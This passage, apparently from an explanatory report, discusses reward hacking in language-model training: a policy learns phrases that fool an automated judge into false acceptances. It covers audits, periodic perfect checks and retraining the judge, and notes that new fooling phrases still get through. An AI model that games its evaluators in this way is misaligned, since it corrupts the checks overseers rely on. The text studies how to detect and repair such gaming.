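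Audits are too slow to serve as the reward. Cai and colleagues used 128 prompts per training step in their experiments. With eight drafts per prompt and 20 claims per draft, each step would produce 20,480 claims. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a perfect check replaced a faulty one at intervals. Using the perfect check every ten steps meant that progress was only delayed, when it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the perfect check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the false acceptance.

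Audits can instead supply examples for repairing the check. In one reviewed study, researchers retrained a judge on the phrases that had fooled it. False acceptances during training then fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed the way eight had before. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The historians would therefore have to repeat the audit after each repair, using narratives the policy wrote since the last one.
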